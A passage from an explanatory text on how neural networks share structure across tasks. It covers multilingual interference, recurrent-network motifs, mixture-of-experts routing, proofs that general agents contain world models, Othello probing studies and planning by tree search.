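−*η* × (*g*_A · *g*_B),

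where *η* is the step size, *g*_A and *g*_B are the two gradients, and the dot means multiplying the slopes weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the gradients agree and B's loss falls, which is *transfer*. If it is negative, they conflict and B's loss rises, which is *interference*.

The one-weight heat forecaster shows both. In the earlier example, the building (building A) used 300 kWh on a cold day, but the forecast was 200. A training step therefore raised the weight from 20 to 22 and the forecast to 220 kWh. If building B uses 250 kWh on an equally cold day, the same step cuts the squared error for B from 2,500 to 900, even though it used no data from B.

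Once the weight passes 25, training on A's record raises it and training on B's lowers it. At 27 the forecast is 270 kWh, which is too low for A and too high for B. Another step on A's record raises the weight to 27.6, which increases B's squared error from 400 to 676. Training equally on both buildings settles the weight at 27.5, where the forecast is 25 kWh too low for A and 25 kWh too high for B.

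The conflict arises because the forecaster can't distinguish between the buildings. If it has a second weight that applies only to building A, both errors disappear when the shared weight is 25 and the second is 5. The shared weight still holds what the buildings have in common. More capacity can therefore remove interference without losing transfer, provided that training uses the new weights to separate the tasks where they differ.

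### The cost of adding languages

Languages are a convenient test because researchers can add them to a model one at a time and measure the effect on the others. Adding languages to a model of fixed size often makes it worse at each of them, an effect known as the *curse of multilinguality*. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *ATLAS*, using 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights.

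One study compared, for pairs of languages, a model trained half on each with a model trained only on the target language. A pair scores zero if the mixed model needs exactly twice as much text in total to reach the same loss, which means the second language neither helped nor harmed. A positive score means the second language helped (transfer), and a negative score means it harmed (interference). Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, while Urdu and Pashto showed significant interference with every other language.

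Overall, interference was more common than help. The average score was −0.23 for language pairs with the same writing system and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. Except among close relatives such as French and Spanish, help in one direction did not predict help in the other. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

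For models with many languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^0.11 / *N*^*α* + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^*β*.

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of weights and *D* the amount of text per language. *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the network and however much text it is trained on, and the other letters are fitted constants. As languages are added, the network needs to be larger (the positive exponent, 0.11), but each language needs slightly less text of its own (the negative exponent, −0.04), which is evidence of transfer.

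According to the formula, serving four times as many languages with no loss of quality requires a network 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The table compares this with training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages.

| Relative to one original model | Four separate models | One larger model |
|---|---|---|
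| Weights to store | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training text | 4 | 2.74 |
| Training computation | 4 | 3.84 |
| Computation per answer | 1 | 1.4 |

The single model saves about two thirds of the storage but only 4% of the training computation, and it takes 40% more computation to produce each answer. The saving in training computation is much smaller than in the earlier example of ten tasks that shared 90% of their training. Needing less training text may matter more than saving computation, since many languages have little text available.

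Some narrower tasks show larger losses. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models on turning informal spellings into standard ones. On average, performance peaked at two or three languages and was about 40% lower at 12. The drop was even steeper, at about 52%, when the researchers held the total amount of text fixed. The experiment could not separate the effect of interference from the possible effects of having fewer weights per language and less training in each.

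In principle, a model could take on more languages with little loss in performance. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a representation needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Doubling the number of languages therefore requires the same added capacity whether the model started with 10 or 200. The paper still found that performance declined in real models, by an amount that varied with the data, the computation and the method of evaluation. This suggests that much of the measured decline comes from how people build and train the models.

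The vocabulary may be one such cause. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that multilingual models were worse than single-language ones at identifying a word's intended meaning, in both English and Spanish. The multilingual models also split more words into several tokens, and their internal encodings were spread less evenly across the available directions. Together with a measure of attention (how a model draws on other words in the text), these differences statistically accounted for the whole gap. This is only a correlation in a limited set of models, but a better vocabulary is easier to provide than a larger network.

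### Shared parts in small networks

Loss figures show whether tasks help each other, but not how a network arranges them internally. Neuroscientists have studied this arrangement in *recurrent networks*, which feed their own activity back in as an input at each moment and so can hold information over time. In a 2019 study that later work built on, a network of 256 units learned 20 laboratory tasks of the kind researchers give to monkeys, such as looking towards a light, looking away from it, or remembering where it was. After training, the units had formed about 15 clusters, and switching off a cluster damaged some tasks and left others intact. The clusters corresponded to operations that several tasks shared, such as reversing a direction.

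In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) worked out what the clusters do in similar networks trained on 15 tasks. They call the reusable parts *dynamical motifs*, patterns of changing activity that each carry out one operation. The motif for remembering a direction is a ring of stable activity patterns, one for each direction. When the light goes off, the network's activity settles into the matching pattern and stays there until it is time to respond. Several tasks that involved remembering a direction used the same ring.

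When Driscoll and colleagues switched off a cluster of units that turned a remembered direction into a response, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Tasks with nothing in common used separate motifs.

Networks share motifs even when they have room for duplicates. Driscoll's team trained networks nearly ten times as large as the originals, without the random noise they normally added, and these still shared motifs. The sharing may depend on the choice of tasks, however. The team built its tasks from a common set of operations and suspects that this is the main reason for the modular structure.

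The shared parts also made new tasks easier to learn. The team trained a network on every task except one, which was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. They then froze the connections between the units and trained only the input that specified the task, a list of 256 numbers, which was enough for the network to learn the new task. Training on just two earlier tasks also worked, as long as one required reversal and the other memory. Without practice at reversal, the network learned the new task much more slowly. The method worked less well for some tasks that needed an operation found in no other task.

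Some evidence points to similar sharing in brains. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded brain activity in monkeys switching between three related tasks and found that the same patterns carried the relevant information in more than one task. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar arrangement in 20 artificial networks trained on five kinds of choice task. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks and almost entirely separate ones for the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another.

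### Separation that single units don't show

The clusters depended on the type of unit used. They usually appeared in networks whose units could produce only positive outputs. Most networks whose unit outputs ranged from −1 to 1 showed hardly any clustering, although those that learned the tasks performed them well. Driscoll and colleagues argued that the same structure was present in these networks but spread across units.

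Suppose a network has two units. Task A depends on the sum of their outputs, and task B depends on the difference between them. Each task uses both units, so switching off either unit damages both tasks. But the sum and the difference are independent, so either can change without affecting the other. A set of such combinations is called a *subspace*.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tested this idea on recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. The researchers looked for two subspaces such that removing the first damaged one task and spared another, while removing the second did the reverse. They gave higher scores to more selective damage. In a network with positive and negative outputs, dividing up single units scored 0.00. Allowing rotated combinations of units, such as their sum and difference, raised the score to 0.37, and more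 flexible combinations raised it to 0.47. In a network with only positive outputs, single units already scored 0.59.

This result comes from one pair of tasks that shared no operations, so it is a favourable case. But it shows that failing to find specialised units is poor evidence that a network lacks specialised parts.

Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models. Each set of sentences they used included an original, a paraphrase, and others with the same grammar as the original but different content. One subspace was better for finding sentences with the same meaning and the other for finding sentences with the same grammar, though the same units contributed to both. Retrieval experiments are weaker evidence than experiments that damage the model, because they show that the information can be separated but not that the model uses it separately.

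### Mixture of experts, step by step

Engineers can also build separation into a network. In an ordinary network, every weight helps process every token. A *mixture of experts* replaces some layers with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

1. The layer receives a list of numbers, *x*, that represents the current token in its context.
2. A small component called the *router* multiplies *x* by its own learned weights to give each expert *i* a score *s*_*i*.
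3. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and doesn't run the others.
4. The router turns the remaining scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
5. Each chosen expert processes *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the shares.

In symbols,

output = Σ *g*_*i* × *E*_*i*(*x*), with *g*_*i* = exp(*s*_*i*) / Σ exp(*s*_*j*),

where *E*_*i*(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and both sums run over the chosen experts only. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and *k* is 2, the first two run. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 × *E*₁(*x*) + 0.27 × *E*₂(*x*).

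Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model released in 2025, has 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. Each of its 94 expert layers has 128 experts and runs eight of them per token. The model therefore uses 6% of its experts but about 9% of its weights, because other parts of the network run for every token. This design lets a model store far more weights than it uses for each token, although the computer still has to hold all of them in memory.

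The design can also reduce interference between tasks. Among the experts, a token changes the weights of only those that processed it, so two tasks that use different experts can't conflict there. They can still conflict in the router and in the parts that every token uses. Dalla Riva's theorems apply to these models too, because the router and the experts together act as one fixed network after training.

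### How far the experts specialise

Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as medicine or law, despite what their name suggests. Training often works against such a division, because developers commonly penalize uneven use of the experts so that no chip sits idle while another is overloaded.

In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts five models used on questions from seven subjects. Their specialisation score is 0 if a model uses all its experts equally for a subject, and rises as it concentrates on fewer. Their isolation score for a subject is 0 if the model uses its experts in the same proportions for every subject, and 1 if it uses none of that subject's experts for the others. These are the results for the three largest models.

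| | Qwen3-235B | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 160 | 256 |
| Experts run per token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Specialisation, medicine | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Specialisation, law | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Specialisation, general knowledge | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Isolation, medicine | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Isolation, law | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Same expert active for 10 tokens | 0.60% | 0.46% | 0.73% |

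The specialisation scores are easier to understand when converted to numbers of experts. If Wang's team used natural logarithms, Qwen3-235B's score for medicine is equivalent to spreading the work evenly over about 48 of its 128 experts. The equivalent is about 100 of 160 for GLM-4.6 and about 188 of 256 for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-235B clearly uses some experts more than others for medical questions, but none of the models comes close to relying on a small group of experts for them.

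The last row gives the share of ten-token stretches in which at least one expert ran throughout, which is below 1% for all three models. Wang and colleagues point out that such continuity is still well above chance. Over five tokens, it was about 3% for Qwen3-235B, against 0.09% for random routing. Even so, the active experts usually change several times within a sentence, so routing is very different from handing a question to a specialist.

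These measurements group tokens by subject, but experts may specialise in something else. An expert that mainly handled numbers or punctuation would be active in medicine, law and programming, so it would look unspecialised in these measurements. The recurrent networks give some reason to expect this, since their clusters matched operations rather than whole tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make use of specialisation by further training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on medical and legal text, with a penalty that steered it towards the experts it already favoured for those subjects. Accuracy rose from 66% to 94.48%, a gain of 28.5 percentage points. They call it a 42.8% absolute gain, but that is roughly the relative increase. The comparison is with the model before the extra training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the steering from that of the 4.5 billion tokens of relevant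 text.

A study of five models describes specialisation as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Its results make it hard to accept that specialisation is necessary. More specialised routing was associated with better results in programming and mathematics, but in other fields the relationship was absent or negative. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of its time, had the least specialised routing of the five.

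Goldfeder and colleagues claim that a general system could match a specialist only by becoming specialised internally. The evidence supports a weak version of this claim, that networks tend to keep unrelated operations apart, in clusters or in subspaces. It doesn't support the stronger version, that a general model is a collection of specialists, one for each subject, because much of the model's internal mechanism is used for many subjects. Even the weak version is a poor argument for building separate systems, since each would have to learn its own copy of the memory, reversal or grammar mechanisms that a single network can share across subjects.

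## Why general agents need a model of the world

A network can tell apart all the situations its tasks require it to and still be unable to predict the result of an action. A *world model* is information inside a system about what will happen next, given a situation and an action. In an office controller, it might include the fact that an hour of heating warms a cold room seven times out of ten. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a capable agent needs such information.

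### Acting with and without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against models in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal description of its surroundings. *Model-free* reinforcement learning follows a similar idea, since the agent isn't separately trained to predict what each action does. Some agents trained this way handle many tasks, and accurate models of real systems are hard to learn.

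On the other hand, people seem to plan with mental models, and an agent can reuse a model for new goals. For example, what an agent knows about how an office boiler behaves is useful whether the owner wants the office warm by eight or the lowest possible gas bill.

The *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must choose its actions by a fixed rule, without randomness. Conant and Ashby counted this rule as a model. But the rule could prescribe the same action in every situation, so a boiler wired permanently on could qualify, although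 it predicts nothing.

### The theorem's agents and goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to bring about a particular state or take a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The *goal depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative.

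The theorem covers imperfect agents. An agent's *failure rate*, *d*, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of them. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

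Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can therefore work out *P* for every action in every state, to within a known error. This means the agent's policy must contain that information.

### Reading a probability from one action

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that an hour of heating warms the cold office with probability 0.7, and that the agent can let the room cool and try again as often as it likes. The goal offers two alternatives:

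- turn a lamp on first, then get a warm room in at most *k* of the next ten attempts
- turn the lamp off first, then get a warm room in more than *k* of the next ten attempts.

The lamp has no effect on the heating, but the agent's first action commits it to one alternative. To choose well, it has to pick the more likely one.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
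|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lamp off |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lamp off |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Lamp on |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Lamp on |

The best agent changes its first action when *k* reaches 7, which corresponds to a success rate of 7 in 10, or 0.7. An observer could therefore estimate the boiler's success rate by watching only the lamp. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete table of what each action does.

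A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose either alternative whenever the worse one is at least half as likely as the better one. This holds when *k* is 6 or 7, so the agent's choice could change at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

### How accurate the model must be

The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

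Each attempt uses two sub-goals. The first is to return to the cold room and run the boiler, and the second is for the outcome. Ten attempts, plus one sub-goal for the lamp, make a goal of depth 21. With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives these limits.

| Goal depth *n* | Largest error when *P* = 0.5 | Largest error when *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
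| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Making the goals ten times as deep cuts the possible error in the agent's model to about a third. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 must have a model accurate to within 0.07, about the same as a far more reliable agent at depth 101.

For rare events, however, the possible error can be larger than the probability itself, as it is at depth 101 for an event with a probability of 0.01. Suppose a pipe bursts after one cold start in a hundred. A goal of depth 101 allows 50 attempts, and the chance of no burst in 50 cold starts is 61%. On every either-or goal about bursts, the best agent will therefore bet on the lower number, exactly as it would if pipes never burst. Over 500 attempts, it should expect about five bursts, and ignoring them would lead to bad choices.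 An agent can thus do well on fairly long tasks without having learned about rare but damaging events.

### Immediate goals need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no information about the size of any transition probability to be optimal for every goal that must be met immediately after its first action.

The reason is that the agent only has to identify which action is most likely to work. If opening a valve warms the room with probability 0.9 and closing it does so with probability 0.2, the agent should open the valve. It should do the same if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the probability of success could be anything from 0 to 1.

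This explains why a thermostat works without a model. The engineer who chose its two temperature limits did any necessary predicting. Many other single-purpose tools give one immediate response to each input, so Brooks's position holds up well for them.

Neither theorem covers a single-purpose tool that works towards one distant goal, such as a chess program. The proof for general agents derives each probability from the point at which changing the goal changes the agent's action. A tool with only one goal has no such point, and many different environments could have the same best policy for that goal. Such a tool may well contain a model, but the theorems don't prove that it must.

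### Recovering a model in practice

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each length. They then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error.

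| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped little when the agent had seen only 500 steps, because asking more questions can't reveal knowledge the agent lacks. After 10,000 steps, the agent had seen each action in each state about 100 times on average. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience.

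None of these agents met the theorem's conditions. Each failed completely on some goals, which makes the guaranteed limit on the error meaningless. The method still worked, and the average error shrank with the square root of the depth the agents could handle, as the formula would predict. In practice, a low average failure rate seems to be enough for the method to work.

The researchers gave these agents an explicit model to plan with, then tested whether the recovery procedure could find that model without access to it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether models arise without anyone building them in.

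### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions.

If an agent chooses at random, the probability can be estimated from its choices only if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices give no information about the probability. Below that limit, the probability can still be estimated from the more likely first action, but less precisely than for an agent that doesn't choose at random. With *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the possible error at depth 101 is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

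The result for hidden states is odder, because even an agent that receives the same observation in every state must contain the probabilities. The either-or goals have no time limit, so an agent can complete its attempts by moving at random, and only its first choice requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, this agent would not need to know the probabilities. Most practical instructions refer partly to states and partly to observations. For example, the owner of an office wants it to be warm but judges this partly by the thermometer. How much an agent must know in such cases is an open question.

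Cifuentes also made the goals much simpler. In the original proof, "at most 7 successes in ten attempts" is shorthand for a list of 968 different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes used goals with just two alternatives, each with a single order. In the office, the agent could choose between failing in a single attempt, which has a probability of 0.3, and succeeding in every one of several attempts. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have 0.24, so the best agent chooses three successes over the one failure, but not four. Those two choices show that *P* is between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n* (more exactly, log *n*/*n*), faster than in the original theorem. An agent that handles only simple pairs of alternatives is also much more realistic.

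### Agents that are good at only some things

Real agents also handle some goals better than others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent chooses from the current state alone and is less than optimal, then for any fixed failure rate below 1, it will do worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it means that few agents will meet the theorem's conditions at great depth.

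Lu and colleagues therefore tie the model to particular transitions. If an agent does well on goals that depend on one transition, its policy must contain an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, and it may be completely wrong about the rest. Their limit on the error is

( 1 / (2(*n* + 1)) + *d* × *P*(1 − *P*) ) / (1 − 2*d*).

For reliable agents at moderate depth, this limit is much tighter than the original. In one of their experiments, at depth 100, it was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original. It is not always tighter, because the part that depends on the failure rate doesn't shrink with depth. With *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, their limit never falls below 0.03, while the original is already below that at depth 1,001.

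They also tested the idea in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can be used to audit an agent in a simulator or a well-measured building, but not in an unfamiliar one.

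### Changed environments and causes

So far, the environment has stayed the same while the goals changed. A controller that serves many buildings must also cope with different environments, often without being told what kind of building it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) shows what such an agent has to store.

Two buildings are both at 15 °C at five in the morning. One has thick stone walls and must start heating now, while the other warms up quickly and should wait. A controller that uses only the current reading will treat them the same and get one wrong. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent close to optimal in both buildings must have different memories in each when it reaches that reading, for instance of how fast the building warmed up the day before. Suppose the wrong choice worsens the result by 10 units, the agent always reaches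 this reading, and it falls short of the best possible result by at most 1 unit in either building. If later losses count as much as early ones, the distributions of its memory in the two buildings must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

This requires only enough memory to tell the buildings apart. A second theorem shows that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a suitable set of short test goals, it also contains an approximate model of what the actions do.

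An agent also needs causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment.

Suppose a fan is usually running when a server room is hot. The heat may switch the fan on, or the fan may blow in hot air from next door. As long as the equipment stays the same, an agent can plan without knowing which causes which, if it knows the probability of each combination of fan and temperature after each of its actions. The direction of cause matters once an engineer disconnects the fan, because the room will get cooler only if the fan was bringing in the heat. Two agents could therefore perform equally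 well on every goal before the change, and only one of them might cope after it.

### Where the information is

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is correct in that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of the world, but their result doesn't rule out the agent learning that model through model-free training.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to keep its model in a separate part or use it for planning. In principle, an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because one could recover the probabilities from the pattern of entries, even though the table computes nothing. The theorem therefore only partly answers Brooks's objection to explicit internal descriptions. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks contain something more like a description.

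The best-known experiments use Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a model trained without the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

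The team then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. Its error rate was 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Because a probe can find information that a network never uses, the team also changed the model's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, which is good evidence that the model was using the board to choose legal moves.

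Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activity, had failed on at least a fifth of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that these probes failed because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. When the squares were labelled by owner, simple probes worked, and simple arithmetic on the activity could change the model's behaviour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

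### Good predictions without the underlying law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict these forces easily, but this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed depending on the data the team used.

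Their general test measures how a network extends a few examples of a new task to cases it hasn't seen. For Othello, the researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on some of them. A network that had learned to represent the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that led to the same position, and should often give different labels to lists that led to different positions. The networks did this only weakly. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is what their original training had tested.

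This is compatible with the earlier Othello results, because a network can work out the board while choosing a legal move and still not rely on it when learning something new. Networks that did better on the test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board.

The orbit network isn't a counterexample to the theorem either, because it took no actions and pursued no goals. Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits accurately from their shapes, decades before Newton explained them. But the result does show that having the kind of model the theorem describes guarantees little. An accurate table of probabilities for one building, for example, contains no law that would apply to the next building. Networks trained on a broad mix of data may do better than one trained only on orbits, but good predictions alone would not show that they do.

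### Several things called a world model

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, a definition that covers several quite different things.

| Type | What it provides | Example |
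|---|---|---|
| State representation | The present situation | The Othello board inside a network |
| Prediction without actions | The next observation, given the past | Tomorrow's heat demand; the next frame of a video |
| Prediction with actions | The next observation, given the past and an action | The temperature in an hour if the boiler runs |
| Latent model | The next internal summary, instead of the next observation | A few numbers for the heat stored in the walls |
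| World-action model | The next observation and the next action together | A robot's next camera image and movement |

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean something that predicts the results of actions. Othello researchers often mean a representation of the current state, which is a weaker claim because a network can represent where the discs are without predicting what a move will do to them. Vafa and colleagues studied a network that could predict orbits without actions, and they looked for the law behind its predictions.

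Whether a model takes actions into account matters most for control. Suppose that past managers ran the boiler on 60% of cold mornings. The room got warm on 70% of those mornings and on 10% of the others. A predictor that ignores actions will correctly give a 46% chance of a warm room, but that number is an average over what the managers happened to do. A new manager can't learn from it that running the boiler raises the chance from 10% to 70%. Video is plentiful but records of actions are scarce, so developers often train on video first and then add a smaller amount of data with actions.

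Language models can learn to predict both actions and their results from the same training. If a text lists a task, an observation, an action and the next observation, the model learns a policy by predicting the action and a world model by predicting the next observation. Zhu cautions that ordinary text training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

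Learning to predict can also help an agent that makes no predictions while it acts. Fast-WAM, a world-action model that Zhu describes, learned to predict future video frames together with actions. While acting, it can choose actions without generating frames, and does about as well as models that generate both.

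## Planning instead of fixed responses

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must have a model of its world, but an agent can have such a model and never use it to look ahead. Some systems go straight from a situation to an action, while others first work out where several possible courses of action would lead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms possible series of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

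### A stored rule and a new request

Suppose the office controller follows a fixed rule to start heating at six on working days and leave the heating off at weekends. As long as each week is like the last, planning adds nothing because, as with the thermostat, the engineer has already done the predicting. Following the rule is also faster than planning.

Then the owner books a meeting for nine on Sunday morning and asks for 19 °C at the lowest cost. At five o'clock the room is at 14 °C. It warms by 2 °C in each hour with heating and cools by 1 °C in each hour without it. Heating costs €2 an hour before seven and €6 an hour after. The stored rule leaves the heating off, so the room is at 10 °C when the visitors arrive. A planner can check all 16 hourly on-off schedules for the four hours.

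| Hours of heating | Temperature at nine | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 °C | €0 |
| 1 | 13 °C | €2 |
| 2 | 16 °C | €4 |
| 3 | 19 °C | €10 |
| 4 | 22 °C | €16 |

The planning system heats from five to seven and for one of the more expensive hours. The working-day rule would also have reached 19 °C, but at a cost of €14. If the owner now sets a limit of €8, the system can use the same calculation to find that 19 °C is impossible and 16 °C is the best available. It can handle both requests without anyone having to write a rule for either.

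A learned policy can take the goal as an input, so it can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it needs practice on similar ones. Zhu also points out that when a policy learns by imitating demonstrations, small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes larger errors.

Plans can also go wrong, because the model they rely on can be wrong. If each hour of heating really adds only 1.5 °C, the €10 plan ends at 17.5 °C. The usual remedy, which engineers call *model predictive control*, is to carry out only the first step, check the result and plan again. At six the room is at 15.5 °C instead of the predicted 16 °C. The new plan is to heat for all three remaining hours, which brings the room to 20 °C.

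### The size of the tree

Sixteen plans are easy to check, but chess has far more possibilities. The usual estimate is 35 legal moves in a position, although *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts it nearer 30 for games played online. Each move leads to a position with about 35 replies, so the possible lines of play form a branching tree. The last column gives the time needed at 200 million positions a second, the speed of Deep Blue.

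| Moves ahead, counting both players | Lines of play | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | Almost none |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 0.008 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 160 days |

Storing the right answer for every position isn't an alternative, since *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 10^47.

A program can skip parts of the tree without changing the result. If it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that another move would let the opponent win a queen, it can reject that other move without examining the opponent's remaining replies. This method, called *alpha-beta pruning*, reduces the 1.5 million lines to about 2,450 if the program happens to examine the best moves first.

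Larger savings require judgement. An *evaluation* estimates who is winning, so the search can stop after a few moves instead of continuing to checkmate. A *move-chooser* estimates which moves are worth searching. If it keeps three moves out of 35 at every turn, looking ten moves ahead means examining 59,049 lines instead of 2.8 quadrillion.

A move-chooser that discards moves outright may discard the winning one. DeepMind's programs instead use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which extends the tree one line at a time and decides at each position where to look next. Leaving out a term that matters only in long searches, the priority of a move is

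*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average evaluation, from 0 to 1, of the lines already tried through the move. *P* is the probability that the move-chooser assigns to the move, *N* is the number of visits to the position so far, and *n* is the number of those visits that went through the move. After 100 visits, three moves might compare like this.

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Priority |
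|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.68 |
| C | 0 (untried) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 |

The next line goes through B, which looks slightly worse than A but has been visited less often. C's priority rises as *N* grows, but the search may not try it for thousands of visits. A short search can therefore miss a good move that the move-chooser underrates.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

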